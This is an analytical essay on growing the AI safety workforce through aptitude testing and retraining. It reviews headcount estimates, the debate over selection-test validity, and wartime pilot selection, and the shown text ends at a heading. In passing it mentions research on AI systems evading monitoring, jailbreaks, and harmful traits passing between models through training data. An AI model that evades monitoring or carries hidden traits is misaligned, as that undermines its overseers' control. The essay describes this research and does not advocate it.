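# Can Aptitude Screening and Retraining Grow the AI Safety Research Workforce Quickly?

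## How many people do AI safety research, and what would screening and retraining change?

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through their own behaviour or through misuse. Some people in the field work on policy, governance and advocacy. Technical work includes alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and AI evaluation, which tests systems for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour and weak safeguards. By the most detailed count, only about 1,100 people worked in the field full-time in 2025, about 600 of them in technical roles.

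AI safety employers complain that they cannot find enough qualified people. One way to find more would be to look far outside the field. Armed forces have long given aptitude tests to recruits who knew nothing about a job, then trained those who scored well. Governments have tried something similar for cyber security. A similar scheme for AI safety would test large numbers of working adults, retrain the top scorers and place them in research jobs.

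### What the work consists of

The alignment problem comes from the way developers build modern AI. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours explains in *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* that developers feed data through a neural network and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until the output looks right, rather than writing out the system's rules. This rewards behaviour that looks good to the developer, even if the system produces it for reasons the developer would not like.

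An experiment by research fellows at the AI company Anthropic illustrates the work. The fellows had a language model with a fondness for owls (the "teacher") generate sequences of numbers. They trained a second model (the "student") on those numbers, and it picked up the fondness for owls. Harmful traits passed to the student in the same way. Rigorously filtering the numbers did not stop the effect, which appeared only when both models had the same base model. A researcher on such a project might spend a day tightening the filter, retraining the student and comparing its answers with those of a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. The harder part comes earlier, when someone has to suspect that the effect exists and design an experiment that would rule out more mundane explanations.

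METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a good example of an organization that does evaluation. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do autonomously and studies their ability to evade monitoring. For its best-known measurements, staff write a task, such as repairing a piece of software, time skilled people doing it, and then record how often an AI system succeeds at it. An evaluator may spend a morning reading the log of one failed run to find out whether the system lacked the ability or the scoring script had a bug.

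Alignment research and evaluation both call for programming, statistics and familiarity with language models. Alignment research also relies heavily on research taste, meaning judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Evaluators more often start from a question someone else has asked, such as whether a system can break into a computer network, and have to produce a trustworthy answer before a deadline. Careful engineering, knowledge of a field such as security or biology, and plain reporting therefore count for more in evaluation. In its job advertisement for *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR asks for people who flag risks early and tell leadership what it needs to know. The two jobs overlap, since inventing a good evaluation is also research. But evaluation resembles software testing, security testing and auditing, so it is probably easier for a retrained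 adult to enter.

### The size of the workforce

The usual figures come from McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists organisations that work on AI safety. McAleese estimated each one's full-time equivalents from its team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, and calls the estimates intuitive guesses. (Two half-time researchers count as one full-time equivalent.) The list for September 2025 had 67 active technical organisations with 604 full-time equivalents, and 49 non-technical ones with about 500. Most of the technical organisations had fewer than ten people. McAleese's earlier tally, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers.

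The field appears to have grown from 400 to 1,100 people in three years, but that growth is uncertain. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also estimated 400, but with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, the top of which is close to the 2025 total. Some of the increase also comes from organisations that McAleese added only in the second round. For technical staff alone, McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21% a year. That rate is probably a little low, because the calculation assumes that every organisation has had its present size since it was founded. For example, it counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010. Growth from 300 to 600 technical staff over the three years works out to 26% a year.

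The larger doubt is whether McAleese's count leaves people out. McAleese lists 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, a total of 85. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, gives Olson's tally as about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at those three companies and xAI, over four times McAleese's figure. The two figures are hard to reconcile because Olson's tally has no stated definition of a safety job and may include policy and content moderation staff.

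McAleese's list also misses university researchers who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and it has few Chinese institutes. It overcounts elsewhere, giving the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge 25 people when perhaps a quarter of them work on the risks in question. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true numbers were probably 50 to 100% higher than the current ones. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers in 2025 instead of 600.

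Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2026. In an undated guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that "probably around 1,000" people research alignment and control (methods for keeping an untrustworthy AI system in check). If the organisations on McAleese's list kept growing at 21 to 26% a year, they had about 730 to 760 technical staff by the autumn of 2026, but this is an extrapolation. METR was listed with 31 people in 2025 and had 35 in August 2026.

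All these totals are based on a broad definition of safety work. In *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, Nguyen and Barnett reserve the word alignment for research on making sure that superintelligent AI shares human values or follows human instructions. The only examples they can name are the Alignment Research Center, probably one newly announced group, and scattered individuals. They say the rest of the field does evaluations, risk assessment, control, policy and other indirect work. By their definition, retraining would be meant to enlarge a group of at most a few dozen people, who do the kind of work where research taste matters most.

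### Why papers multiplied faster than people

The publication figures are more dramatic. The table covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019, and put 2,328 in the safety category.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
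| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold, while McAleese's technical head count doubled. The conferences grew about two and a half times, which explains a small part of the gap. Most of the gap exists because the papers and the head count cover different people. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 with a retrievable full text, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. The others came largely from researchers who are on no list of safety staff, and who may write one paper on jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) between two on other topics. The count of full-time equivalents leaves these researchers out, although the table includes their papers.

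Counts of conference papers also miss much of what dedicated safety staff produce, because they publish it as reports or blog posts. The 2,328 papers include 657 on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, but only 55 on evaluating dangerous capabilities and nine on control. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, a similar tally of AI companies' publications, opens with a warning that the measurement is accurate but its connection to the quantity of interest is dubious. Paper counts are poor evidence of the workforce's size, but they do show that many machine learning researchers outside the field can already do some of its work. A retrained accountant or engineer would be competing with them for jobs.

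### The present way in

Newcomers typically take an introductory course, then do a fellowship (a mentored research placement lasting a few months), then look for a job. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists the programmes open to outsiders. Several are meant for people changing careers, and most say applicants need no doctorate or machine learning publications. MATS, one of the best known, ran a ten-week fellowship in autumn 2026 that offered fellows $5,000 a month to live on, $8,000 a month for computing, and mentors from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI (MATS, 2026).

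MATS has become harder to get into, accepting 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, MATS (2026) reports in an analysis of its selection. A cohort has room for roughly 120 fellows with 100 mentors, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. According to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one unsuccessful applicant spent 22 hours on the MATS application: four on the general form, 13 on applications to individual mentors, two on a timed coding test and three on a trial piece of work.

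Even with these odds, research fellowships across the field expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the whole workforce on McAleese's 2025 list. Yet employers say they are short of people. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says the organisation can raise the money to grow many times over but is held back by a lack of talent, even with salaries of up to $503,000. Her remarks appear in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider article. New laws could worsen the shortage. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a Massachusetts bill that would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, and finds too few people with the skills to carry them out. There can be both a surplus of fellows and a shortage of staff if employers want people who need little supervision,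 since supervisors are also scarce.

### What a screening scheme would do differently

The current route into the field draws on people who have already heard of AI safety, can program and have 22 hours to spare for an application. A screening scheme would start with a short, cheap test open to a far larger group, including mid-career adults who have never considered the field. It would then spend heavily on months of full-time training for the few who did best, and place them with an employer.

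The first step calls for an aptitude test, which measures the ability to learn a kind of work and suits people who do not yet know it. The MATS coding test instead checks a skill the applicant already has. The three-hour MATS trial task is close to a work sample, in which the candidate does part of the job. Work samples appeal to employers, but a person who has never done the job may fail one and still be able to learn it.

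Judging a test requires a criterion, the outcome the test is supposed to predict, such as a supervisor's rating after a year or a pass at the end of a course. The test's validity is the correlation between scores and the criterion, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for perfect prediction. Validity is hard to measure because employers mostly see how the people they accepted turned out.

Suppose 1,000 engineers, teachers and accountants take a test for evaluation work and the programme has places for 100. The selection ratio, the share of applicants accepted, is 10% (at MATS in summer 2026 it was about 5%). Suppose also that 200 of the 1,000 would become competent evaluators if the programme trained everyone, a base rate of 20%. If the organisers chose trainees at random, they could expect 20 of the 100 to succeed. With a test of validity 0.3 they could expect about 37, and with validity 0.5 about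 52, assuming that scores and later performance both follow a bell curve. Even with the better test, the programme would turn away about 148 people who would have become competent evaluators.

The number of successful trainees depends as much on the base rate, the share of people who could learn the job, as on the test. If only 20 of the 1,000 people could learn alignment research, a base rate of 2%, the same test of validity 0.5 would yield about nine successes among the 100 trainees. Choosing trainees at random would yield about two, but even with the test the programme would pay to train about 91 people who would not succeed.

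The last measure is the conversion rate, the share of trainees who end up working in the new specialty. If 26 of the 52 competent evaluators find jobs in AI evaluation and the others return to their old occupations, the conversion rate for the 100 trainees is 26%. Published rates should be interpreted with care. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 former fellows, but only those who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and its classification of who works in AI safety is partly subjective.

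For the scheme to enlarge the workforce, three conditions have to hold together:

1. The tests find able people. Scores have to predict success in people with no background in the field, and they have to pick out some whom fellowships and employers would otherwise have missed.
2. Training makes them competent. A high score shows at most that a person can learn the work, and the months of instruction have to bring that person to a standard an employer will accept. Better training raises the base rate, so it helps even when the test stays the same.
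3. Jobs and supervisors exist. Somebody has to pay the new evaluator or researcher and check the work.

In the example, a thousand tests and a hundred training places produce 26 new evaluators, equal to about 4% of the technical staff on McAleese's 2025 list. If employers had openings for only ten, the scheme would add only ten, no matter how good the test was.

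## How well do selection tests predict performance at work?

The obvious aptitude test for a large screening scheme is a test of general cognitive ability, which is what scores on reasoning, vocabulary and arithmetic tests have in common. For about 25 years, the standard estimate of its correlation with job performance was 0.51. A 2022 reanalysis lowered the estimate to 0.31, and data from this century suggest about 0.22. Several prominent researchers reject both revisions, and much of the disagreement is about one statistical correction.

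### Where the figure of 0.51 came from

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. They reported a validity of 0.51 for ability tests, 0.54 for work samples, and 0.51 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. They still put ability tests at the centre of hiring because these tests are cheap, suit any job and had thousands of studies behind them, compared with 89 for structured interviews.

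Most of these studies compare the test scores of 40 to 70 employees with some measure of their performance, usually a supervisor's rating. Chance has a large effect in groups that small. Duvall (1981), in *Predictive Validation of a Computer Programmer Selection Test*, had scores and ratings for 32 programmers at a tax-processing company. If a test's true validity is 0.3, a sample of 32 people can easily show a correlation anywhere from −0.05 to 0.59. Until the late 1970s psychologists took this kind of scatter to mean that a test worked in some workplaces and failed in others. Schmidt and Hunter argued that most of it was sampling error. (AI safety fellowships, with their small cohorts, face the same difficulty when they check their own selection scores.)

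A meta-analysis gets around the problem by pooling many small studies and averaging their correlations, with larger samples given more weight. The 0.51 comes from a US Department of Labor database of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. These employees had taken the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which state employment offices used to match unemployed people with jobs. The average for technicians and skilled workers in this database was only 0.26, as Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) show in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, before two corrections roughly doubled it.

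One correction adjusts for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree, and their ratings typically correlate at about 0.6. No test can predict the part of a rating that depends on which supervisor gave it. To estimate how well the test would predict ratings without that noise, analysts divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability: 0.26 / √0.60 = 0.34.

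The other correction, for range restriction, is the one in dispute.

### How the range restriction correction works

If a company hires only people with high test scores and later checks whether the scores predicted performance, it can only compare people with similar scores. Effort, luck and temperament explain most of the differences in their performance, so the test looks weak, although it may have kept out many people who would have done badly. An employer deciding whether to use the test needs to know how well it predicts performance among all applicants.

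Let *R* be the correlation between score and performance among all applicants, and *r* the correlation among those hired. Let *S*x and *S*y be the standard deviations of scores and performance among all applicants, and *s*x and *s*y the same among those hired. The derivation assumes that performance rises with score along a straight line, and that hiring by score changes neither the slope of this line nor the scatter of performance around it.

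1. The slope is the same in both groups: *R* · *S*y / *S*x = *r* · *s*y / *s*x.
2. The scatter around the line is the same in both groups: *S*y² (1 − *R*²) = *s*y² (1 − *r*²).
3. Write *U* for *S*x / *s*x, the number of times wider the applicants' scores are. Squaring the first equation and dividing it by the second removes the performance terms: *R*² / (1 − *R*²) = *U*² · *r*² / (1 − *r*²).
4. Solving for *R* gives the correction: *R* = *U* · *r* / √(1 + *r*² (*U*² − 1)).

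This correction, called Thorndike's Case II, applies when the employer hired people based on the test itself. John Hunter, who analysed the GATB data, estimated that the standard deviation of scores among employees in a typical job was 0.67 times that of the working population. *U* is then 1 / 0.67, or 1.49. With the 0.34 from above, the formula gives 1.49 × 0.34 / √(1 + 0.34² × 1.23), which is about 0.47. Ones and Viswesvaran list 0.49 for the same group of jobs with this type of correction.

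### Why Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimates

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, accept the formula but argue that earlier meta-analyses used the wrong values of *U*. In a predictive validity study, the employer tests applicants, hires some of them and measures their performance later. In a concurrent study, researchers test people who already work there. Only predictive studies normally record applicants' scores, so estimates of *U* came mostly from them. Analysts applied those estimates to every study, although about 80% were concurrent.

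Employees in a concurrent study got their jobs through interviews, references or other tests. This narrows the range of their scores on a new test only to the extent that the old hiring method measured the same thing. Suppose employers hired the half of their applicants with the highest interview scores, and those scores correlated 0.5 with the ability test. The employees' test scores would still have about 92% of the applicants' spread, and correcting for the difference would raise a correlation of 0.34 with job performance only to about 0.36. When the true value of *U* is unknown, Sackett and colleagues prefer to leave out the correction and accept a slight underestimate.

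*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and new estimates. The table below shows nine of the selection methods it covers. "Low end" is the validity that a method would exceed in about 90% of workplaces. The last column gives the difference between the average scores of White and Black test takers, in standard deviations.

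| Selection method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, revised | Low end | White–Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| General cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
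| Interests | 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.08 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.49 |

Some of the changes had causes other than range restriction. The estimate for interests rose because Sackett and colleagues measured how well a person's interests fit the particular job, according to a summary published by SIOP, the American professional society for work psychologists. Other changes came from newer data.

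The methods at the top of the table are the ones closest to the job, which makes them hard to use for recruiting beginners. Job knowledge tests and work samples are of little use with people who have never done the work. Biographical questionnaires can work for beginners, but finding out which answers distinguish good employees from bad ones takes a large sample of past employees, which a field with several hundred technical staff would struggle to supply. Structured interviews are feasible if the questions avoid job-specific content, though Sackett and colleagues could not tell whether they predict as well for inexperienced candidates. The validity of structured interviews also varies widely, with the middle 80% of values running from 0.18 to 0.66.

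Interviewing thousands of people is also expensive. An ability test is still among the strongest methods that suit beginners and that an organiser can buy and use immediately, although AI has made it easy to cheat on an unsupervised online version. Mid-career applicants tend to offer their years of work as a qualification, but years of experience (the bottom row) barely predict performance, even within the same job.

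### The case against the revision

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* by describing conditions under which concurrent studies do have serious range restriction. Ones and Viswesvaran went further, arguing that the restriction is documented for ability tests. The GATB manual gives the standard deviation of scores in each sample, and 88% of the studies behind the revised figure for ability used the GATB. Hunter compared those standard deviations with the working population's and got a ratio of 0.67. Sackett and colleagues thought 0.67 implausible for concurrent studies and made no correction for range restriction.

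That number is surprisingly low, because an employer would have to hire strictly by test score, taking about the top 64% of applicants, to narrow the range that much. Most employers in the database did not hire by GATB score. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend the correction but concede that nobody has a solid explanation for the narrowing. They found that most of the jobs were entry-level and only 4% of the studies covered jobs requiring a degree, so educational requirements cannot account for much of it.

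Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, suggests that people tend to move into jobs that match their ability, and that employers judge reasoning and learning ability in interviews even when they use no formal test. Cucina and Hayes doubt that people sort themselves this way, because people are poor judges of their own ability.

Another objection is that if predictive studies really had much narrower ranges of scores than concurrent ones, their uncorrected validities should be lower. Cucina and Hayes cite a large meta-analysis of clerical jobs that found validities of 0.23 in predictive studies and 0.21 in concurrent ones. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, add that the amount of narrowing depends on the test. Employees' scores on ability tests typically have about 70% of the unrestricted spread, while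 their scores on personality tests have more than 90%. A blanket rule against correcting would therefore understate the validity of ability tests most.

In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied that they favour correction whenever the necessary information exists, but that most studies in a meta-analysis do not record how the employees were hired. They calculated that range restriction becomes serious in a concurrent study only if the original hiring method correlated above 0.7 with the new test and the employer hired 10% of applicants or fewer, a combination they consider uncommon.

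Both sides have discussed a compromise. Applicants for a given job have scores about 10% less spread out than the whole workforce, so an analyst could shrink the workforce figure by 10% before calculating *U*. Ones and Viswesvaran and Oh and colleagues support this, while Sackett and colleagues are sceptical. Here is what each assumption does to the same observed correlation of 0.26, after the correction for unreliable ratings:

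| Assumed spread of employees' scores | Corrected validity |
|---|---|
| Same as applicants (no correction) | 0.34 |
| 92% of applicants' spread | 0.36 |
| 74%, Hunter's figure after the 10% adjustment | 0.43 |
| 67%, Hunter's figure | 0.47 |

Ones and Viswesvaran's preferred method, which accounts for indirect selection through other hiring criteria, gives a validity of 0.66 for these jobs. By contrast, Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, calls any use of corrected validities for selection "a dubious practice".

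The critics seem to have the better argument about the old data, since an unexplained standard deviation is still a measurement and ignoring it is hard to justify. But the right correction also depends on who will take the test. If a scheme invited every working adult, applicants' ability would vary roughly as much as it does in the whole workforce, which was Hunter's comparison. If it advertised to engineers and accountants, most applicants would be graduates, whose scores are closer together, so a lower validity would be more realistic.

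The tests also predict performance better in more complex jobs. Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 was for jobs of medium complexity, which make up 62% of American jobs. They gave 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for unskilled ones. Kulikowski objects that the revised 0.31 mixes all these jobs together, so it can't fairly be compared with 0.51. The pattern does not depend on the disputed correction, because the uncorrected averages in Ones and Viswesvaran's table also fall from 0.32 for professional jobs to 0.13 for unskilled ones. Correcting the 0.32 only for unreliable ratings gives about 0.41. AI safety research is surely complex work, so on the old data 0.4 would be a cautious estimate for it.

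### Data from this century

The GATB data are more than 40 years old, and newer studies find weaker relationships. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covers 40,740 people in 153 samples from this century. The average observed correlation was 0.16. Correcting for unreliable ratings, and for range restriction in the predictive studies only, raised it to 0.22.

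Ones and Viswesvaran criticised an early version of this work because 82 of its 114 studies were concurrent and received no range correction. They also suspected that the sample was biased. By 2000 most researchers thought the value of ability tests was settled, so later papers may have come disproportionately from people with contrary results or a new test to promote. Cucina and Hayes find the trend paradoxical, because ability tests predict best in complex jobs and the economy has moved towards such jobs.

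*A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) offers an explanation based on 649 validity coefficients from four periods, using the GATB and the Wonderlic, a short commercial ability test. Applicants for the same occupation have become more alike in ability, which the paper attributes to rising education. Employers use degrees as a crude ability test, so people with low scores no longer reach the applicant pool. When analysts compare employees with recent applicants for the same occupation, the range correction is minimal in about 75% of cases. At the extremes, the implied correlation is about 0.65 with the old corrected estimates and about 0.16 with the recent ones.

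If they are right, the tests still measure the same ability but are less useful once universities have sorted people. A screening scheme could then gain most from a test by dropping degree requirements and testing people whom employers usually filter out. It would gain less from testing graduates in technical occupations.

Fine (2025) gave the same assessment to employees and applicants at two large financial institutions, with 2,942 and 2,880 people. Selection had not narrowed the applicants' range of scores, yet the observed validities did not differ significantly between the two groups. Correcting the employees' figure for range restriction would therefore probably have overestimated validity. This supports Sackett and colleagues, but only weakly for ability tests, because Fine found signs that applicants had tried to make a good impression, which people can do on a questionnaire but hardly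 on a reasoning test.

### Ability tests predict learning better than supervisors' ratings

Nearly all these figures use supervisors' ratings as the measure of performance. Ratings reflect helpfulness, reliability and office politics as well as skill, and a supervisor may see little of the actual work. Ability tests predict skill much better when researchers measure it directly. Cucina and Hayes reanalysed older data in which some studies used ratings and others used hands-on tests, where observers watched employees do parts of the job. Ability correlated 0.27 with the ratings and 0.49 with the hands-on tests. Neither figure includes a range correction, so the dispute over those corrections cannot explain the gap.

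Sackett and colleagues caution that a hands-on test measures what people can do when they try their hardest for a short time, while a supervisor sees how they usually perform. Usual performance probably matters more for a researcher who works on a problem for months with little supervision. An evaluator who has a week to find out whether a model can break into a computer network works under conditions closer to those of the hands-on test.

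The other strong case for ability tests is that they predict success in training. Schmidt and Hunter put their validity at 0.56 for training success and 0.51 for job performance. The 0.56 relied on the same range correction, and Sackett and colleagues note that nobody had yet re-examined the training figures as they had the job figures. Other evidence suggests that re-examination would leave much of the 0.56 in place. Cucina and Hayes cite a study of 26,097 trainees at ten US Navy training schools that used a different correction and found a validity of 0.55. Sackett and colleagues call cognitive ability "the best available predictor" for jobs that require long and expensive training.

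The organisers of a retraining scheme will see course results within months but job performance only years later. They could easily judge a selection test a great success because it predicts who does well on the course, even if it predicts much less well who will do good research afterwards.

### What the programmer studies found

Programming is the best-studied occupation that resembles technical AI safety work. In the 1960s and 1970s, many companies had to hire people who had never programmed, and they used IBM's Programmer Aptitude Test and competing tests to choose them. *Validity Generalization Results for Computer Programmers* (Schmidt, Gast-Rosenberg and Hunter, 1980) pooled studies of the IBM test and estimated its validity at 0.73 for job performance and 0.91 for success in training.

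Those numbers are too high to take literally. They include corrections of the kind that Sackett and colleagues criticise, and a validity of 0.91 would leave almost no room for motivation, teaching or prior knowledge to affect how trainees did. The difference between them is more informative. The test predicted success in learning to program better than it predicted performance as a programmer, which is consistent with the results for other jobs. Studies of mathematical background show a similar difference. IBM's researchers found in 1961 that having a mathematics degree was not significantly related to performance as a programmer, yet mathematical background was the best predictor of results in an introductory college programming course.

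The year before, Schmidt, Hunter and colleagues used the same test in *Impact of Valid Selection Procedures on Work-Force Productivity* (1979) to estimate the value of selecting programmers better. They asked supervisors to put a dollar value on the work of an average programmer and of one better than 85% of colleagues. The difference was about 55% of average pay. Employers gain most from a test when people differ this much, because choosing the wrong person costs more. However, the 55% figure is the supervisors' guess. Studies that measured output in simpler jobs, such as grocery clerk and adding machine operator, found differences of 10 to 25%.

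### Score gaps between groups

Cognitive ability tests have the largest gap between White and Black test takers of any method in the table, averaging 0.79 standard deviations. A strict cutoff magnifies the gap. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a cutoff that admits 5% of White applicants admits about 0.7% of Black applicants. The same cutoff on a structured interview, where the gap is 0.23, would admit 3% of Black applicants. Tests that more closely resemble the job can also have large gaps, such as 0.67 for work samples.

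Under the 1998 figures, employers who cared about both performance and diversity faced a hard trade-off over ability tests. Sackett and colleagues calculated that dropping the ability test from a set of six selection methods would have cut their combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46. With the revised figures, it falls only from 0.61 to 0.56. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024), which updates the underlying correlations, therefore suggests that the debate about validity and diversity should move from ability tests to other methods.

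Kulikowski replies that removing a standardised test can also do harm, because interviewers have prejudices and tend to favour confident people. He adds that there is no robust evidence that ability tests underpredict the performance of racial or ethnic minorities. People with similar scores generally perform similarly.

The revised figures also reduce how much an ability test adds to an interview. Scores on the two correlate at about 0.3. With the 1998 validities, adding the test to an interview raised the combined validity from 0.51 to 0.63. With Sackett and colleagues' figures, it rises from 0.42 to about 0.46, and with the estimate from this century's data, it rises only to 0.43. The test is therefore close to redundant for a scheme that can interview everyone, but useful for one with 5,000 applicants and time to interview 300.

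### What a given validity buys

A test with a validity of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in performance. It can still be useful when there are many applicants for each place, because the top applicants score far above average.

If test scores follow a bell curve, the top 5% of scorers are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Their average score is the height of the curve at that point divided by the share selected, which is 0.103 / 0.05 = 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. For each standard deviation in score, expected performance rises by a number of standard deviations equal to the test's validity, so the average gain over random selection is validity × 2.06. That gain is 0.45 standard deviations with a validity of 0.22, 0.62 with 0.3, and 1.03 with 0.5.

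The average gain matters if every improvement in performance is useful. If trainees either reach the standard an employer needs or do not, the success rate is more informative. H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables for calculating it in 1939. Their reasoning goes as follows, for a programme that accepts 5% of applicants when 20% of them could succeed:

1. If 20% of all applicants would succeed, the standard for success lies 0.84 standard deviations above average performance.
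2. With a validity of 0.3, an applicant who scores 2.06 has an expected performance of 0.3 × 2.06 = 0.62, which is 0.22 short of the standard.
3. People with the same score still differ in performance. The spread among them is √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.95 standard deviations.
4. The shortfall is therefore 0.22 / 0.95 = 0.23 of that spread. On a bell curve, about 41% of people lie above such a point.

An exact calculation, which averages over everyone in the top 5%, still gives about 41%. The test doubles the success rate from 20%, but most of the people it selects will fall short. The next table repeats the exact calculation for other validities and base rates, always with 5% of applicants accepted.

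| Validity | 2% could succeed | 20% could succeed | 50% could succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 2% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 33% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 41% | 74% |
| 0.4 | 9% | 49% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 58% | 88% |

Moving from the lowest to the highest validity estimate in the dispute over corrections raises a programme's success rate by perhaps 25 percentage points in the middle column. The base rate matters more. A programme with a validity of only 0.2 and a base rate of 50% has a higher success rate than one with a validity of 0.5 and a base rate of 20%.

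Testing more applicants for the same number of places helps only modestly. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants for 100 places, selecting with a test of validity 0.3 produced about 37 competent evaluators. Testing 2,000 applicants would produce about 41. The extra testing may still be worthwhile if a test costs a few dollars and a training place costs tens of thousands.

All these gains are relative to choosing at random, which few organisations do. *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, a chapter of the US National Academy of Sciences' 1989 report on the GATB, made this point against Hunter's famous estimate that employers who hired through the US Employment Service would gain about $80 billion a year if it referred people by test score. The academy's committee rejected his validity figure of 0.5, as Sackett and colleagues did 33 years later. It argued that employers already had some ability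 to pick good workers, so the calculation should count only the improvement in validity, which was probably 0.1 to 0.3. After further adjustments, it put the gain at $1.5 billion to $10 billion.

The committee also noted that a good worker hired by one firm is no longer available to another, so the economy gains only if people move to jobs where their ability makes more difference. The same applies to retraining a capable engineer as an AI evaluator. A validity coefficient can show that the engineer is likely to do the new job well, but not that the new job is a better use of the engineer.

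## What did military and air traffic control programmes achieve by testing and training recruits?

Armed forces and the US air traffic control service have tested and trained beginners on a far larger scale than any AI safety programme. Their tests predicted well who would pass training school, but the best-documented set of scores predicted later careers poorly. After the US government fired most of its air traffic controllers in 1981, it found plenty of applicants to replace them, but the new recruits took years to qualify fully.

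### How the Army chose pilots in the Second World War

Until January 1942, an applicant for US Army flight training had to have two years of college or pass an essay examination on nine college subjects. A flight surgeon then interviewed him and rated him on 21 personality attributes. Damos (2011), in *A Summary of the Technical Pilot Selection Literature*, a history written for the Air Force, explains that the Army gave up this method because it could not supply enough pilots for the war. There were also too few flight surgeons to interview every applicant.

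Psychologists under John Flanagan wrote a qualifying examination to replace the college requirement. It was a paper test of 150 questions on reading, vocabulary, mathematics, mechanical problems, current affairs and practical judgement. Local boards gave it to applicants and scored it on the spot. It was meant to exclude only men with little chance of finishing the course, so a large share passed. Those who failed could try again after 30 days.

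Men who passed this examination and the medical checks went on to a much longer set of tests, the Aircrew Classification Battery. Robert Thorndike, one of the psychologists, described it as a full day of printed tests and half a day on apparatus (Thorndike (1956), in *Tests as Long Range Predictors of Vocational Careers*). On one device, the candidate turned two handles like those of a lathe to keep a pointer on a moving target. The psychologists weighted each test according to how well it predicted success in pilot training, then added up the weighted scores to get a composite pilot score on a nine-point scale. They used different weights to calculate composites for navigators and bombardiers. More than half a million men took the battery during the war.

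At first the Army used the battery only to decide which job a man would train for. From December 1942 it also set a minimum score for pilots, which it adjusted during the war as its need for men changed.

The psychologists chose the first tests with little reference to theory, and borrowed the early apparatus from university laboratories. Later they collected reports on 1,000 students who had failed flying school and sorted the reasons into 20 categories, such as poor judgement, nervousness and difficulty in dividing attention. They wrote tests for these weaknesses, tried them on cadets and kept the ones that predicted results. They removed finger dexterity from the pilot score after about a year, for example, because it did not predict results. This trial and error requires a steady supply of students and a large staff. DuBois (1947), in *The Classification Program*, credits more than a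 thousand psychologists and assistants with gathering and processing the data.

The main criterion was whether a student passed or failed elementary flight training, the first of three flying stages. Some Army documents contain arguments for using success in combat instead. But combat performance was very hard to rate, depended on much besides the pilot's skill, and came many months after the test, while results from the flying schools arrived within five or six months.

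### The men who trained regardless of their scores

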